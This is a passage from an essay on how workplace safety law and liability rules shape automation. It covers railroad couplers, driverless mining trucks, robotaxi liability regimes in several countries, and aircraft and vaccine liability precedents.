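The model law takes effect only where an Australian state or territory adopts it, as Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* explains. Tasmania has enacted the same duty to eliminate risks, in nearly identical words.

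Britain's rules are more direct about particular tasks. Regulation 6 of the Work at Height Regulations 2005 requires employers to avoid work at height when it is "reasonably practicable to carry out the work safely otherwise than at height". The Confined Spaces Regulations 1997, which cover places such as tanks and sewers, forbid entry for work "unless it is not reasonably practicable to achieve that purpose without such entry". HSE, the British safety regulator, advises employers to avoid entry, for example by doing the work from outside.

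### How a cheaper drone makes climbing unlawful

Employers must meet these duties only so far as is "reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 mining case, British courts have let an employer leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble of avoiding it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test is stricter than the Hand formula, under which a precaution is unnecessary if it costs more than the harm it prevents.

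Suppose a surveyor charges £150 to climb and inspect a roof, and has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal fall each time. If a death is valued at £2 million, the expected harm is £40 per inspection. Suppose also that a court would treat a cost of more than three times the harm, or £120, as grossly disproportionate. (Courts don't use a fixed multiple.) A drone that can do the same inspection safely gets cheaper over several years.

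| Price of drone inspection (invented) | Extra cost over climbing | Climbing under the Hand formula | Climbing under the British duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| £600 | £450 | Not negligent | Lawful |
| £200 | £50 | Not negligent | Breach |
| £170 | £20 | Negligent | Breach |

The surveyor, the roof and the regulation are the same in every row. Climbing becomes unlawful because the drone's price has fallen. At £200, an employer who sent the surveyor up would break the law, even though the drone costs more than the value of the harm it prevents.

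The duty applies to a task, though, not to an occupation. Somebody may still have to climb up to replace a cracked tile that the drone finds, or to do an inspection that requires tapping the tiles.

The alternative to sending in a worker also has to be safe. Australia's model regulations forbid bringing an ignition source into a confined space where it could cause a fire or explosion. An ordinary electric robot could therefore be illegal in a fuel tank that a person with the right equipment is allowed to enter.

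The model regulations require an employer to review a control when it no longer reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which could happen when a better machine comes on the market. The workers' safety representative can also ask for that review. If a representative does so to protect a colleague from a dangerous tank, the employer might end up giving some of the colleague's work to a robot.

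The model regulations also require people who design or build tanks and similar structures to eliminate the need for anyone to go inside, so far as is reasonably practicable. This is probably cheapest at the design stage, because a designer can add an opening for a cleaning machine before the tank is built.

### The American approach

American law regulates how a worker enters a confined space but generally leaves the employer to decide whether anyone should. In construction, OSHA's *1926 Subpart AA* (2026) defines an "entry employer" as one that "decides that an employee it directs will enter a permit space". That employer needs a permit, an attendant outside and a rescue plan. OSHA's *Permit-Required Confined Spaces* (1993) took a similar approach for other industries.

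The American rules for falls also give employers a choice. On most construction work six feet or more above a lower level, a contractor can use guardrails, nets or harnesses. In Australia, a contractor can use harnesses only if it isn't reasonably practicable to work on the ground or put up something like a guardrail.

OSHA follows part of the hierarchy of controls for airborne chemicals by requiring employers to use feasible measures such as ventilation before relying on respirators. It could also try to use the general duty clause against an employer that refused to buy a robot, though probably not for work in confined spaces, because they have their own rules.

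American employers have a financial reason to keep people out of permit-required confined spaces. OSHA defines entry as any part of a person's body crossing the opening, so sending in a robot doesn't count. An employer that uses a robot saves the cost of the permit, the attendant and the rescue arrangements, but it may decide that the saving isn't worth it and send in a person instead.

### The men between the railroad cars

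Congress has sometimes gone further and banned a dangerous way of working. In the 1880s, American railroads joined freight cars with a link and pin. As one car rolled toward another, a worker stood between them, guided an iron link into a slot and pulled his hand away before the cars met. With his other hand he dropped in a pin to hold the link. The International Labour Office's 1920s study *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers* reports that Americans called the device the "man killer".

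The U.S. Congress' Safety Appliance Act of 1893, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, required automatic couplers, which lock when two cars bump together. Workers had to be able to release them "without the necessity of men going between the ends of the cars". The act also required enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train without men working hand brakes on top of moving cars.

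Liability had given railroads little reason to act. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 at the time, because courts often held that workers had accepted the danger. At that rate, the 310 coupling deaths in 1893 would have cost the industry about $62,000. The Act set a penalty of $100 for each violation, so the penalties for using two illegal cars could equal the cost of a brakeman's death. It also stopped railroads from arguing that a worker hurt by illegal equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

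The Act added to a change that had already begun. Aldrich found that railroads began fitting the new equipment after 1888, partly because it made them more productive. About a quarter of rolling stock had automatic couplers by 1893. Railroads also had reason to want a federal law, because cars traveled over many companies' lines and states had begun to impose conflicting rules. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) reports that the American Railway Association came to support a national standard that would override the state rules.

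Railroads took seven years to comply. The original deadline was January 1898, but the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, extended it to August 1900. Even then, a railroad's automatic couplers might not work together. PastPaperHero's *Johnson v. S. Pac. Co., 196 U.S. 1 (1904)* describes a worker in Utah who lost a hand joining a locomotive to a dining car with a different make of coupler. The Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that the couplers had to work with each other. In 1908 it also ruled that a railroad could not escape liability under the Act by showing it had taken reasonable care of its equipment.

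#### What the casualty figures prove

The rates below are calculated from yearly figures for trainmen hurt while coupling and uncoupling cars, reprinted in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993).

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Deaths per 1,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
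| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

From 1893 to 1908, the death rate fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent. But much of the fall in deaths came in the first year, when the deadline was still far off and a depression had cut traffic. From 1894 to 1908, the death rate fell by only 38 percent, and in 1904 it was nearly back to its 1894 level. The fall in injuries depends much less on which years are compared.

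The best evidence that couplers prevented injuries is that coupling injuries fell while other injuries didn't. In the International Labour Office's figures, coupling injuries dropped from 12.9 to 2.4 per 1,000 railroad employees between 1893 and 1907, while injuries from all causes rose from 36 to 52, so a general improvement in safety can't explain the drop. Better reporting may account for some of the rise in total injuries, but it would also have made the drop in coupling injuries look smaller than it was.

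Railroads were already buying automatic couplers, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement the Act caused. Automatic couplers also may not have been the only solution, since Britain had a similar death rate without using them widely. According to Aldrich, coupling killed 0.74 of every 1,000 British trainmen in 1901 and 0.78 of every 1,000 American trainmen. British workers joined freight wagons with a long pole, which let them stand clear of the gap.

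Neither the pole nor the coupler eliminated the need for workers. The Act banned standing between the cars, but people still had plenty of work to do beside them. American railroads employed 57 percent more trainmen in 1908 than in 1893, as traffic grew.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Driverless haul trucks, which carry ore, coal and waste rock around open-pit mines, eliminate the driver's job. They have spread much faster than driverless trucks on highways. The data firm GlobalData has counted them for several years, most recently in *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). Its earlier counts appear in Mining Technology's *China global leader autonomous surface mining trucks* and S&P Global (2023).

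| | World | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Nearly 1,600 | – | 975 |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | – |

The 2026 total includes trucks that are equipped to drive themselves but don't yet, so the number running without a driver is lower. Even so, growth has been fast. Mining Technology had expected close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030. China accounted for about 95 percent of the increase in the latest year.

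#### Private roads and one operator

A mining company owns the road, decides who may use it, and can track every vehicle and change the traffic rules at short notice. A robotaxi company has none of this control and has to cope with whatever motorists and road crews do.

The mining company also receives most of the benefits, including lower wage costs, more output and fewer injuries to its workers. Unlike a railroad, it doesn't need equipment that matches other companies' equipment, so it can convert a whole fleet at once. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* reports that ten mines have 30 percent of the world's driverless and remote-controlled equipment of the types it tracks. One Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, has 420 driverless trucks.

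#### Injuries, output and collisions

Much of the evidence on the results of automation comes from the companies that use it. Rio Tinto began using driverless trucks in Western Australia in 2008 and reported around the start of 2018 that it had attributed no injuries to them. The company also reported that each one ran about 700 hours a year more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less.

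The output figures are plausible, since a driverless truck doesn't stop for meals or shift changes. The injury record is encouraging but is weak evidence about deaths. Rio Tinto had about 80 driverless trucks at the time. If all of them had run for ten years with four human drivers each, those drivers would have worked about 3,200 years in total. At the American mining death rate of 13.7 per 100,000 workers a year, fewer than one of them would have died on average, so a fleet with human drivers would probably have had no deaths either.

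In 2014, a driverless truck at a mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a water cart driven by a person, and the two collided. In 2019, a driverless truck hit a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, with nobody in either truck. The first accident is more worrying because the person in the water cart couldn't tell from a driver's face or gestures what the truck was about to do. Mines can reduce that danger by keeping people out of the area or by showing them each truck's planned path on a screen.

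#### Safety law, wages or distance?

Safety law is a poor explanation for most of this growth. Western Australia did not bring Australia's model safety law into force until 2022, fourteen years after Rio Tinto's first driverless trucks. However, the state's earlier mining law also required employers to protect workers as far as practicable. American mines have adopted the trucks even though they have no general duty to eliminate risk. Pitts (2026) reports that Komatsu put its 1,000th very large driverless truck to work at a Nevada gold mine in April.

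A rough calculation suggests that mines have a much stronger financial motive than safety motive for removing drivers. A truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers, because two work each day while two are off. If each costs the mine $100,000 a year, removing them saves $400,000, less the cost of the technology and the people who supervise it. At the American mining death rate, the four drivers together have about a 0.05 percent chance of a fatal accident each year. If a death is valued at $9 million, the figure Smith used for road deaths, avoiding that risk is worth about $4,900 a year. Counting nonfatal injuries would raise this amount, but it would have to be about eighty times larger to match the wages.

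The saving on wages also affects what the law requires. If a regulator subtracts it from the cost of the truck, a driverless truck may cost the mine nothing extra, and the mine would struggle to argue that buying one is "not reasonably practicable". But such a mine already has a good reason to buy the truck. The duty matters more for a mine that hesitates because of habit, a union agreement or the trouble of converting.

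Labor costs more at remote mines. Mining companies fly workers to the iron ore region of Western Australia and house them there, whereas people can supervise driverless trucks from Perth. Quarries tend to be closer to towns, but Mining Technology reports that Heidelberg Materials, a cement and stone company, has agreed to put driverless systems on more than 100 trucks over three years. If many quarries do the same, remoteness can't be the main reason companies automate their trucks.

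Wages alone don't explain automation in China as well, since they are lower there than in Australia. Truck size may be part of the reason. A new Chinese model described by EACON Mining Technology (2026) carries 136 metric tons, while Komatsu's 1,000th truck carries 290, so a mine with the smaller trucks needs about twice as many drivers to move the same rock. The Chinese government has also promoted replacing miners with machines as a safety policy since 2015, so official pressure may have mattered more there than in Australia. Separating these causes would require comparing similar mines under different safety laws or with different labor costs, which truck counts can't do.

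#### The drivers and the mechanics

Suncor, a Canadian oil sands company, announced in 2018 that it would introduce more than 150 driverless trucks and expected a net loss of about 400 jobs. This is between two and three jobs per truck, fewer than the four drivers in the calculation above, partly because driverless fleets create some new work. Australian mining companies have emphasized retraining drivers for other jobs, such as supervising trucks from a control room. As with highway trucks, retraining doesn't help people who would have become drivers later.

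Driverless trucks still leave some of the most dangerous work to people. Mechanics change tires that are taller than they are and can burst with lethal force, and they repair hydraulic systems that hold pressure after the engine stops. Battery-electric trucks add high-voltage equipment. Even EACON's new truck, which has no cab, needs people to service it. People also have to recover broken-down trucks and maintain the roads.

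A truck that runs 6,700 hours a year instead of 6,000 needs about 12 percent more of any maintenance that depends on hours of use. GlobalData lists longer tire life among the benefits that mining companies seek, and fewer tire changes would offset some of that extra work. In Australia, the duty to eliminate risk covers the mechanic as well as the driver. A mine must use a machine that can safely remove a wheel while the mechanic stands back, unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the danger.

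## Laws that reassign or limit liability

Legislatures can change who pays for an accident as well as what employers must do to prevent one. Suppose a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel turns across a bike lane at dusk and hits a cyclist, who suffers a $1 million loss. The cyclist had no light and was 20 percent to blame. One company operates the robotaxi, and another wrote its software.

To collect $800,000 in most American states, the cyclist must prove that the software was defective or that the operator was careless. Other systems require less proof or make a different company pay. The last row of the table is a 2019 proposal by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin.

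| System | Who pays the cyclist | What the cyclist must prove | If nobody was careless and the software had no defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most American states | Software maker or operator | A defect or carelessness | Nobody pays |
| Britain | The robotaxi's insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer still pays |
| Germany | The operator, through its insurer | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation | The operator's insurer still pays |
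| EU product liability directive | Software maker | A defect, with some help from the court | The maker doesn't pay |
| Abraham and Rabin | A fund financed by makers | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation | The fund still pays |

### Britain's insurers pay first

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays anyone the car injures while it is driving itself, including the person in the driver's seat. The Act still reduces payments for the victim's own fault, so our cyclist would get $800,000. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, most likely the software maker. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) praises this system because victims get paid quickly, while insurers and makers, who deal with each other repeatedly, settle efficiently.

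To recover the money, the insurer still has to prove a defect or carelessness. If that costs $200,000, the insurer has reason to try after paying $800,000, but not after paying $20,000 for a cyclist's broken wrist. The cyclist is paid either way, but unless insurers combine small claims, the operator pays through its premiums for small injuries caused by the maker's errors. This matters less for a company like Waymo, which both runs the cars and develops the software.

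Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", with offenses such as speeding that the car commits while driving itself. That person must still take over after a proper warning. A company called the authorised self-driving entity, usually the car's maker or software developer, is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorization, and withholding safety information can be a crime. The Act would not have protected the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, because Autopilot required him to watch the road.

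The 2018 insurance rules took effect in April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government recognizes as self-driving. In 2025 the government said it would fully implement the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027, after small pilots of driverless services. British courts have therefore had little chance to test the system, and nobody knows how often insurers will recover money from manufacturers.

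### Germany's strict liability for the keeper

German law makes a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that controls it and runs it for their own benefit, strictly liable for injuries it causes. The main exception is for injuries caused by an extraordinary outside event. If a robotaxi injures a cyclist, its operator is the keeper, so the cyclist can claim directly from the operator's insurer, which may then seek repayment from the software maker. A 2021 law, also in force, allows driverless vehicles in approved areas but requires a human "technical supervisor" who can shut the vehicle down remotely.

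Talley worried that strict liability would discourage automation. That could happen in Britain, where a pedestrian hit by a car on black ice can claim from its insurer if the car was driving itself but gets nothing if a careful human was driving. The risk is much smaller in Germany, where the vehicle's keeper pays in both cases. Germany does set a higher cap on strict liability for deaths and injuries when the vehicle is driving itself, at €10 million per crash instead of €5 million. Victims can claim more if they prove fault.

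Germany has had strict liability for motor vehicles since 1909 and still built one of the world's largest car industries, so strict liability alone evidently doesn't stop a technology. But German courts have no civil juries or punitive damages and award far less for pain and suffering, so the same rule could cost much more in Texas.

### The new EU directive

Member states must write the EU's new product liability directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It applies alongside motor insurance rules like Germany's. A victim can use it to sue the maker, and so can an insurer that has already paid the victim.

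The directive explicitly covers software, so the cyclist could sue the software company even if it never built a car. The company is also liable for defects it introduces through later updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

The cyclist still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence. Courts can presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the cyclist may only need to show that a defect was likely. These rules would help most in a case like *Benavides*, in which Tesla wrongly told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist.

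Cars already on the market stay under the old 1985 directive unless an update changes them so much that they count as new products, so robotaxis in service at the same time could fall under different rules for years.

### The federal bills in the United States

Congress considered three main proposals in 2026, and none had become law by November.

The SELF DRIVE Act would set national rules for automated vehicles. A House subcommittee approved it 12–11 in February, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat and sponsor of the bill, withdrew her support and voted no. Under the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*, 2026), states could not ban the sale of an automated vehicle, "in whole or in part", if its maker had prepared a safety case. They also could not impose their own crash-reporting requirements.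 They would keep their powers over traffic, registration and insurance, and over vehicle operation where it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system.

That last phrase could cause a lot of litigation. California's order barring Waymo from freeways restricted where its cars could operate, but it was based on how they performed in work zones. Waymo could argue that the bill removed the state's power to issue such orders, and California could answer that the order did not prohibit anyone from selling a car.

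Most injury suits could still go ahead under the bill, because complying with its safety-case and reporting rules would not "exempt a person from liability at common law". Existing vehicle safety law contains a similar sentence, but it doesn't protect every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. No federal standard yet covers how software should respond to cyclists, so our cyclist's claim looks safe for now. A future standard that gave makers a choice of methods might block some claims.

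Consumer and safety groups opposed an earlier draft in a January letter, *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (Schmidtke, Brooks, Doroshow and colleagues, 2026). They called the draft's protection for injury suits "extremely ambiguous" and objected that it defined the software as the driver, since nobody can ticket software or hold it responsible in court. The February text omits that definition and expressly protects most of the state powers listed in the letter, but it still doesn't restrict mandatory arbitration, the groups' other main complaint. The cyclist never accepted the robotaxi company's terms of service and could go to court, while a passenger hurt in the same crash might have to arbitrate. Arbitration can still be expensive for companies, as the $40 million award against Uber showed.

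#### Trucks

The BUILD America 250 Act, the transportation funding bill, includes the first federal framework for automated trucks and buses. The 62–2 vote reported in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) was only a committee vote, despite the title. The full House has not voted on the bill and is unlikely to before the new Congress, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Democrats take over the House in January, and Rick Larsen, the likely chair of the transportation committee, wants to start from this bill.

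Under the bill, the maker of a Level 4 or 5 truck would normally take on a human driver's duties while the truck drives itself. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the maker would count as the driver for liability purposes. Someone hit by a truck that ran a red light could then argue that the maker drove carelessly, without having to find a defect in the code. The bill also leaves strict liability unchanged, so the new duties would add to the maker's existing liability.

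The federal trucking regulator can set aside a state safety rule that is stricter than a federal one, but only if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. The regulator has rarely used this power for ordinary trucks. A California law requiring a human operator would probably stay in force until the regulator ruled against it.

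#### A bar on some lawsuits

A much shorter proposal could do more to limit injury suits. Under current law, meeting a federal vehicle safety standard "does not exempt" anyone from common-law liability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would change those words to "exempts" for claims that a vehicle should have exceeded the standard. The U.S. Senate's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in August, has the same aim. The American Trucking Associations, a lobby that supports the bill, says the BUILD America 250 Act includes similar language.

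Such a law would probably have defeated the Ortiz family's suit against Daimler, in which the family argued that the company should have installed automatic braking before any federal rule required it. Freight companies might also try to use the law, because the existing sentence covers any "person", not just manufacturers. If they succeeded, an employer could ignore better equipment without risking liability until regulators made it mandatory, and Hand's reasoning about the tugboats would matter much less for vehicles.

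The effect on our robotaxi is harder to predict. With no federal standard for driving, the cyclist could argue that the software had no standard to exceed. But if Congress also made the safety case a federal standard, the maker could argue that preparing a safety case was enough.

### What the lawyers and the companies want

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argues that lawsuits protect people when regulators don't. In *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity*, its chief executive, Lipsen (2026), calls trial lawyers "the last and best defense" for consumers. The association has opposed NHTSA's proposals to collect less information about automated vehicles' crashes and to allow vehicles without manual brakes. Its objection about crash data is the stronger of the two, since outsiders like IIHS need those reports to check companies' safety claims. Lipsen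 is also open about the members' own stake, accusing corporations of trying to "end lawyers' practices". Trial lawyers usually take a percentage of what their clients win, so they would lose a lot of business under a system that paid victims without a lawsuit.

The developers' trade group wants one set of national rules. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, its head, Farrah (2026), asked senators to put a comprehensive framework in the transportation bill. Land Line reports that Farrah told them innovators have to fight "with one hand behind their backs" without one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) adds that conflicting state rules would help China, which it says already leads in automated miles and rides. These arguments support uniform vehicle rules, but they don't show that injured people should lose the right to sue. Companies would gain from both uniform rules and the bar on lawsuits.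 Two insurance trade groups also support the bar, and their members pay many of the claims it would prevent.

Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, goes further and calls the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. But Waymo has kept expanding without a new federal law, so it's hard to believe that lawyers are its main obstacle. Trial lawyers do have influence in Congress. Courtney's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* reports that when they turned against AV START, an earlier federal bill, its supporters lost backing they had considered critical for winning Democratic votes. The lawyers had been willing to accept part of that bill on their own terms, however, and Hinkle (2026), in *Testimony SB 909 / HB 1295*, similarly opposed a Maryland bill as drafted but offered support with amendments.

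Marginal Revolution proposes relying on compulsory insurance and largely dropping product liability, because insurers could use fleet data to charge dangerous vehicles more. But insurance depends on liability law more than this proposal allows for. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so a statute or a court still has to decide who owes what. Britain's Act does that, and it keeps product liability so that insurers can recover from makers. Fleet data also takes time to become useful, since insurers can't rely on a handful of claims.

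### Making manufacturers pay for every injury

Abraham and Rabin argued that once machines do most of the driving, searching for a careless driver or a defective design will waste time and money. Under their plan, which they call manufacturer enterprise responsibility, makers of highly automated vehicles would finance a fund that pays for any injury arising from the vehicles' operation. Victims would receive compensation without proving a defect but would give up the right to sue. The plan resembles workers' compensation in that respect, with the maker in the employer's place.

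The cyclist would get paid sooner and more reliably, though limits on payments for pain could reduce the total. The maker's costs would be more predictable, and it would have a reason to prevent any injury it could prevent cheaply, including those that no jury would blame on a defect.

But human drivers would still be liable only for carelessness, so the plan could recreate the problem in the earlier cost-shifting example. Abraham and Rabin would therefore wait until about a quarter of vehicles on the road were automated. Waiting avoids burdening a new industry, but it leaves claims to ordinary lawsuits during the years when evidence is scarcest and uncertainty does the most harm.

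#### The case for leaving the law alone

John Villasenor argued in *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (2014) that courts had adapted product liability to many earlier technologies and could do the same for driverless cars. Bryant Walker Smith's later work broadly supports that view. Courts that decide case by case can also respond to facts a legislature did not anticipate. The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects courts to keep deciding liability case by case unless lawmakers write clearer rules.

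In *Benavides*, a jury divided the blame between a distracted driver and a flawed driver assistance feature without any new statute, but the verdict came more than six years after the crash. Existing law can probably handle severe cases sensibly, but it's a poor way to compensate someone for a minor injury such as a broken wrist. Britain's insurer-first rule could fix that problem without replacing the rest of accident law.

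#### Volvo's promise

Companies can also take on liability voluntarily. In October 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo had no such car on sale, so the promise had no immediate cost.

Volvo's promise also had limits. Erik Coelingh, a Volvo engineer, told the BBC that the company would pay for flaws in the car's design but not when the customer misused the technology or another vehicle caused the crash. Product liability law would already have made Volvo pay for many of those flaws. The promise could still reassure a buyer who feared having to pay for the software's mistakes. But a cyclist hit by one of the cars would have trouble enforcing it, because Volvo made it in a speech and had no contract with the cyclist. A written promise to cover every claim, backed by insurance, would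 be worth much more.

### Small aircraft and the 1994 limit

People who fear that lawsuits will stop automated vehicles often cite the small-aircraft industry. American manufacturers' yearly liability costs reportedly rose from $24 million in the late 1970s to $210 million in 1985. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most suits against makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane is 18 years old. Cessna then built a new factory and resumed production.

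The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's shipment figures include business jets as well as small propeller planes.

| Year | American-made planes shipped |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 |
| 1983 | 2,691 |
| 1985 | 2,029 |
| 1994 | 928 |
| 2000 | 2,816 |
| 2007 | 3,279 |

Shipments tripled in the six years after the law passed, so it probably helped. But even in 2007 they were less than a fifth of the 1978 level. They had already fallen by 85 percent by 1983, before liability costs peaked. Fuel prices, high interest rates, recession, cuts in veterans' benefits for flight training and a large stock of durable used planes reduced demand. The recovery after 1994 coincided with a long economic boom.

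Manufacturers often cited a misleading figure of about $100,000 in liability costs per plane. Dividing the $210 million liability bill by the 2,029 planes shipped in 1985 gives about $103,000, but most claims concerned planes sold years earlier. Spread over 1978's production, the same bill would have been about $12,000 per plane. The collapse in sales therefore made liability look much worse per plane, while liability also contributed to the collapse. Closing a factory does not end claims over planes already in use, although those claims can leave a company unable or unwilling to build more.

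Prices did not return to their old level. A basic Cessna 172 cost roughly $34,000 in 1981, or about $60,000 in 1997 dollars. The version Cessna brought back cost about $125,000 in 1997. Better equipment accounts for some of the difference.

After the law passed, fatal accidents fell from about 1.8 per 100,000 flight hours in 1994 to 1.2 in 2000. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok tested whether the law caused the decline. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) reports that planes became about 14 percent less likely to have an accident once their makers were no longer liable for them. Helland and Tabarrok attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care when they could no longer expect to recover damages from the maker.

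That explanation wouldn't apply to the cyclist, who can't inspect the robotaxi's sensors or choose its route. Congress seems to have recognized the difference, because the aircraft law still lets people on the ground sue over old planes.

### Childhood vaccines and the 1986 fund

Vaccines are a better example of lawsuits threatening a useful product. In the early 1980s, parents began suing makers of DTP, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, over seizures and brain damage. Suits rose from a handful a year to more than 200 in 1985. Two of the three commercial suppliers stopped selling the vaccine in 1984, though one soon returned. Health officials told doctors to postpone some booster shots to save supplies. The price per dose rose from well under a dollar at the start of the decade to $11.40 in 1986, and the maker attributed about $8 of that to liability.

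In *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994), economist Richard Manning tested whether litigation had raised the price of the DTP vaccine by comparing it with a similar vaccine that lacked the pertussis component. The second vaccine attracted few lawsuits, and its price rose far less. General inflation or higher manufacturing costs should have affected both products, so Manning attributed most of the DTP increase to litigation.

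The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a federal compensation program, which began operating in 1988. A family must apply to the program before it can sue. The family doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective, and for listed injuries that appear within a set time, the program presumes that the vaccine was the cause. A tax on each dose, originally $4.56 for DTP, pays for the awards. The program pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of our cyclist's $1 million loss were for pain and suffering, a similar program would pay $650,000.

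Lawsuits over DTP dropped sharply, its price stopped climbing and the remaining makers stayed in the market. Families and their insurers still paid for injuries through the tax, but makers could predict the cost. The country still ran short of eight of its eleven routine childhood vaccines in 2001 and 2002, partly because of production problems and companies leaving a low-profit market. New vaccines arrived in the 1990s, though scientific advances and government purchasing probably explain more of that than liability law does.

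Vaccine makers still improved safety after the law removed most lawsuits. During the 1990s they replaced the old pertussis component with one that caused fewer fevers and other reactions, although its protection fades sooner. Later research also failed to show that the old vaccine caused permanent brain damage, so juries and insurers may have put a price on a harm that was mostly not real. They could make similar mistakes about driverless cars, but the cause of a crash is usually easier to establish than the cause of a child's seizures because there are vehicle logs and video.

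Liability costs made up about 70 percent of the price of DTP vaccine in 1986 and equaled about 15 percent of aircraft makers' sales in 1985. Large trucking fleets now spend roughly 7 percent of their operating costs on crashes. Vehicles therefore look more like aircraft than vaccines, unless makers end up bearing most of the cost or insurers refuse to cover a fault that could affect a whole fleet. A compensation fund could charge by the mile instead of by the dose, much like the fees Smith estimated.
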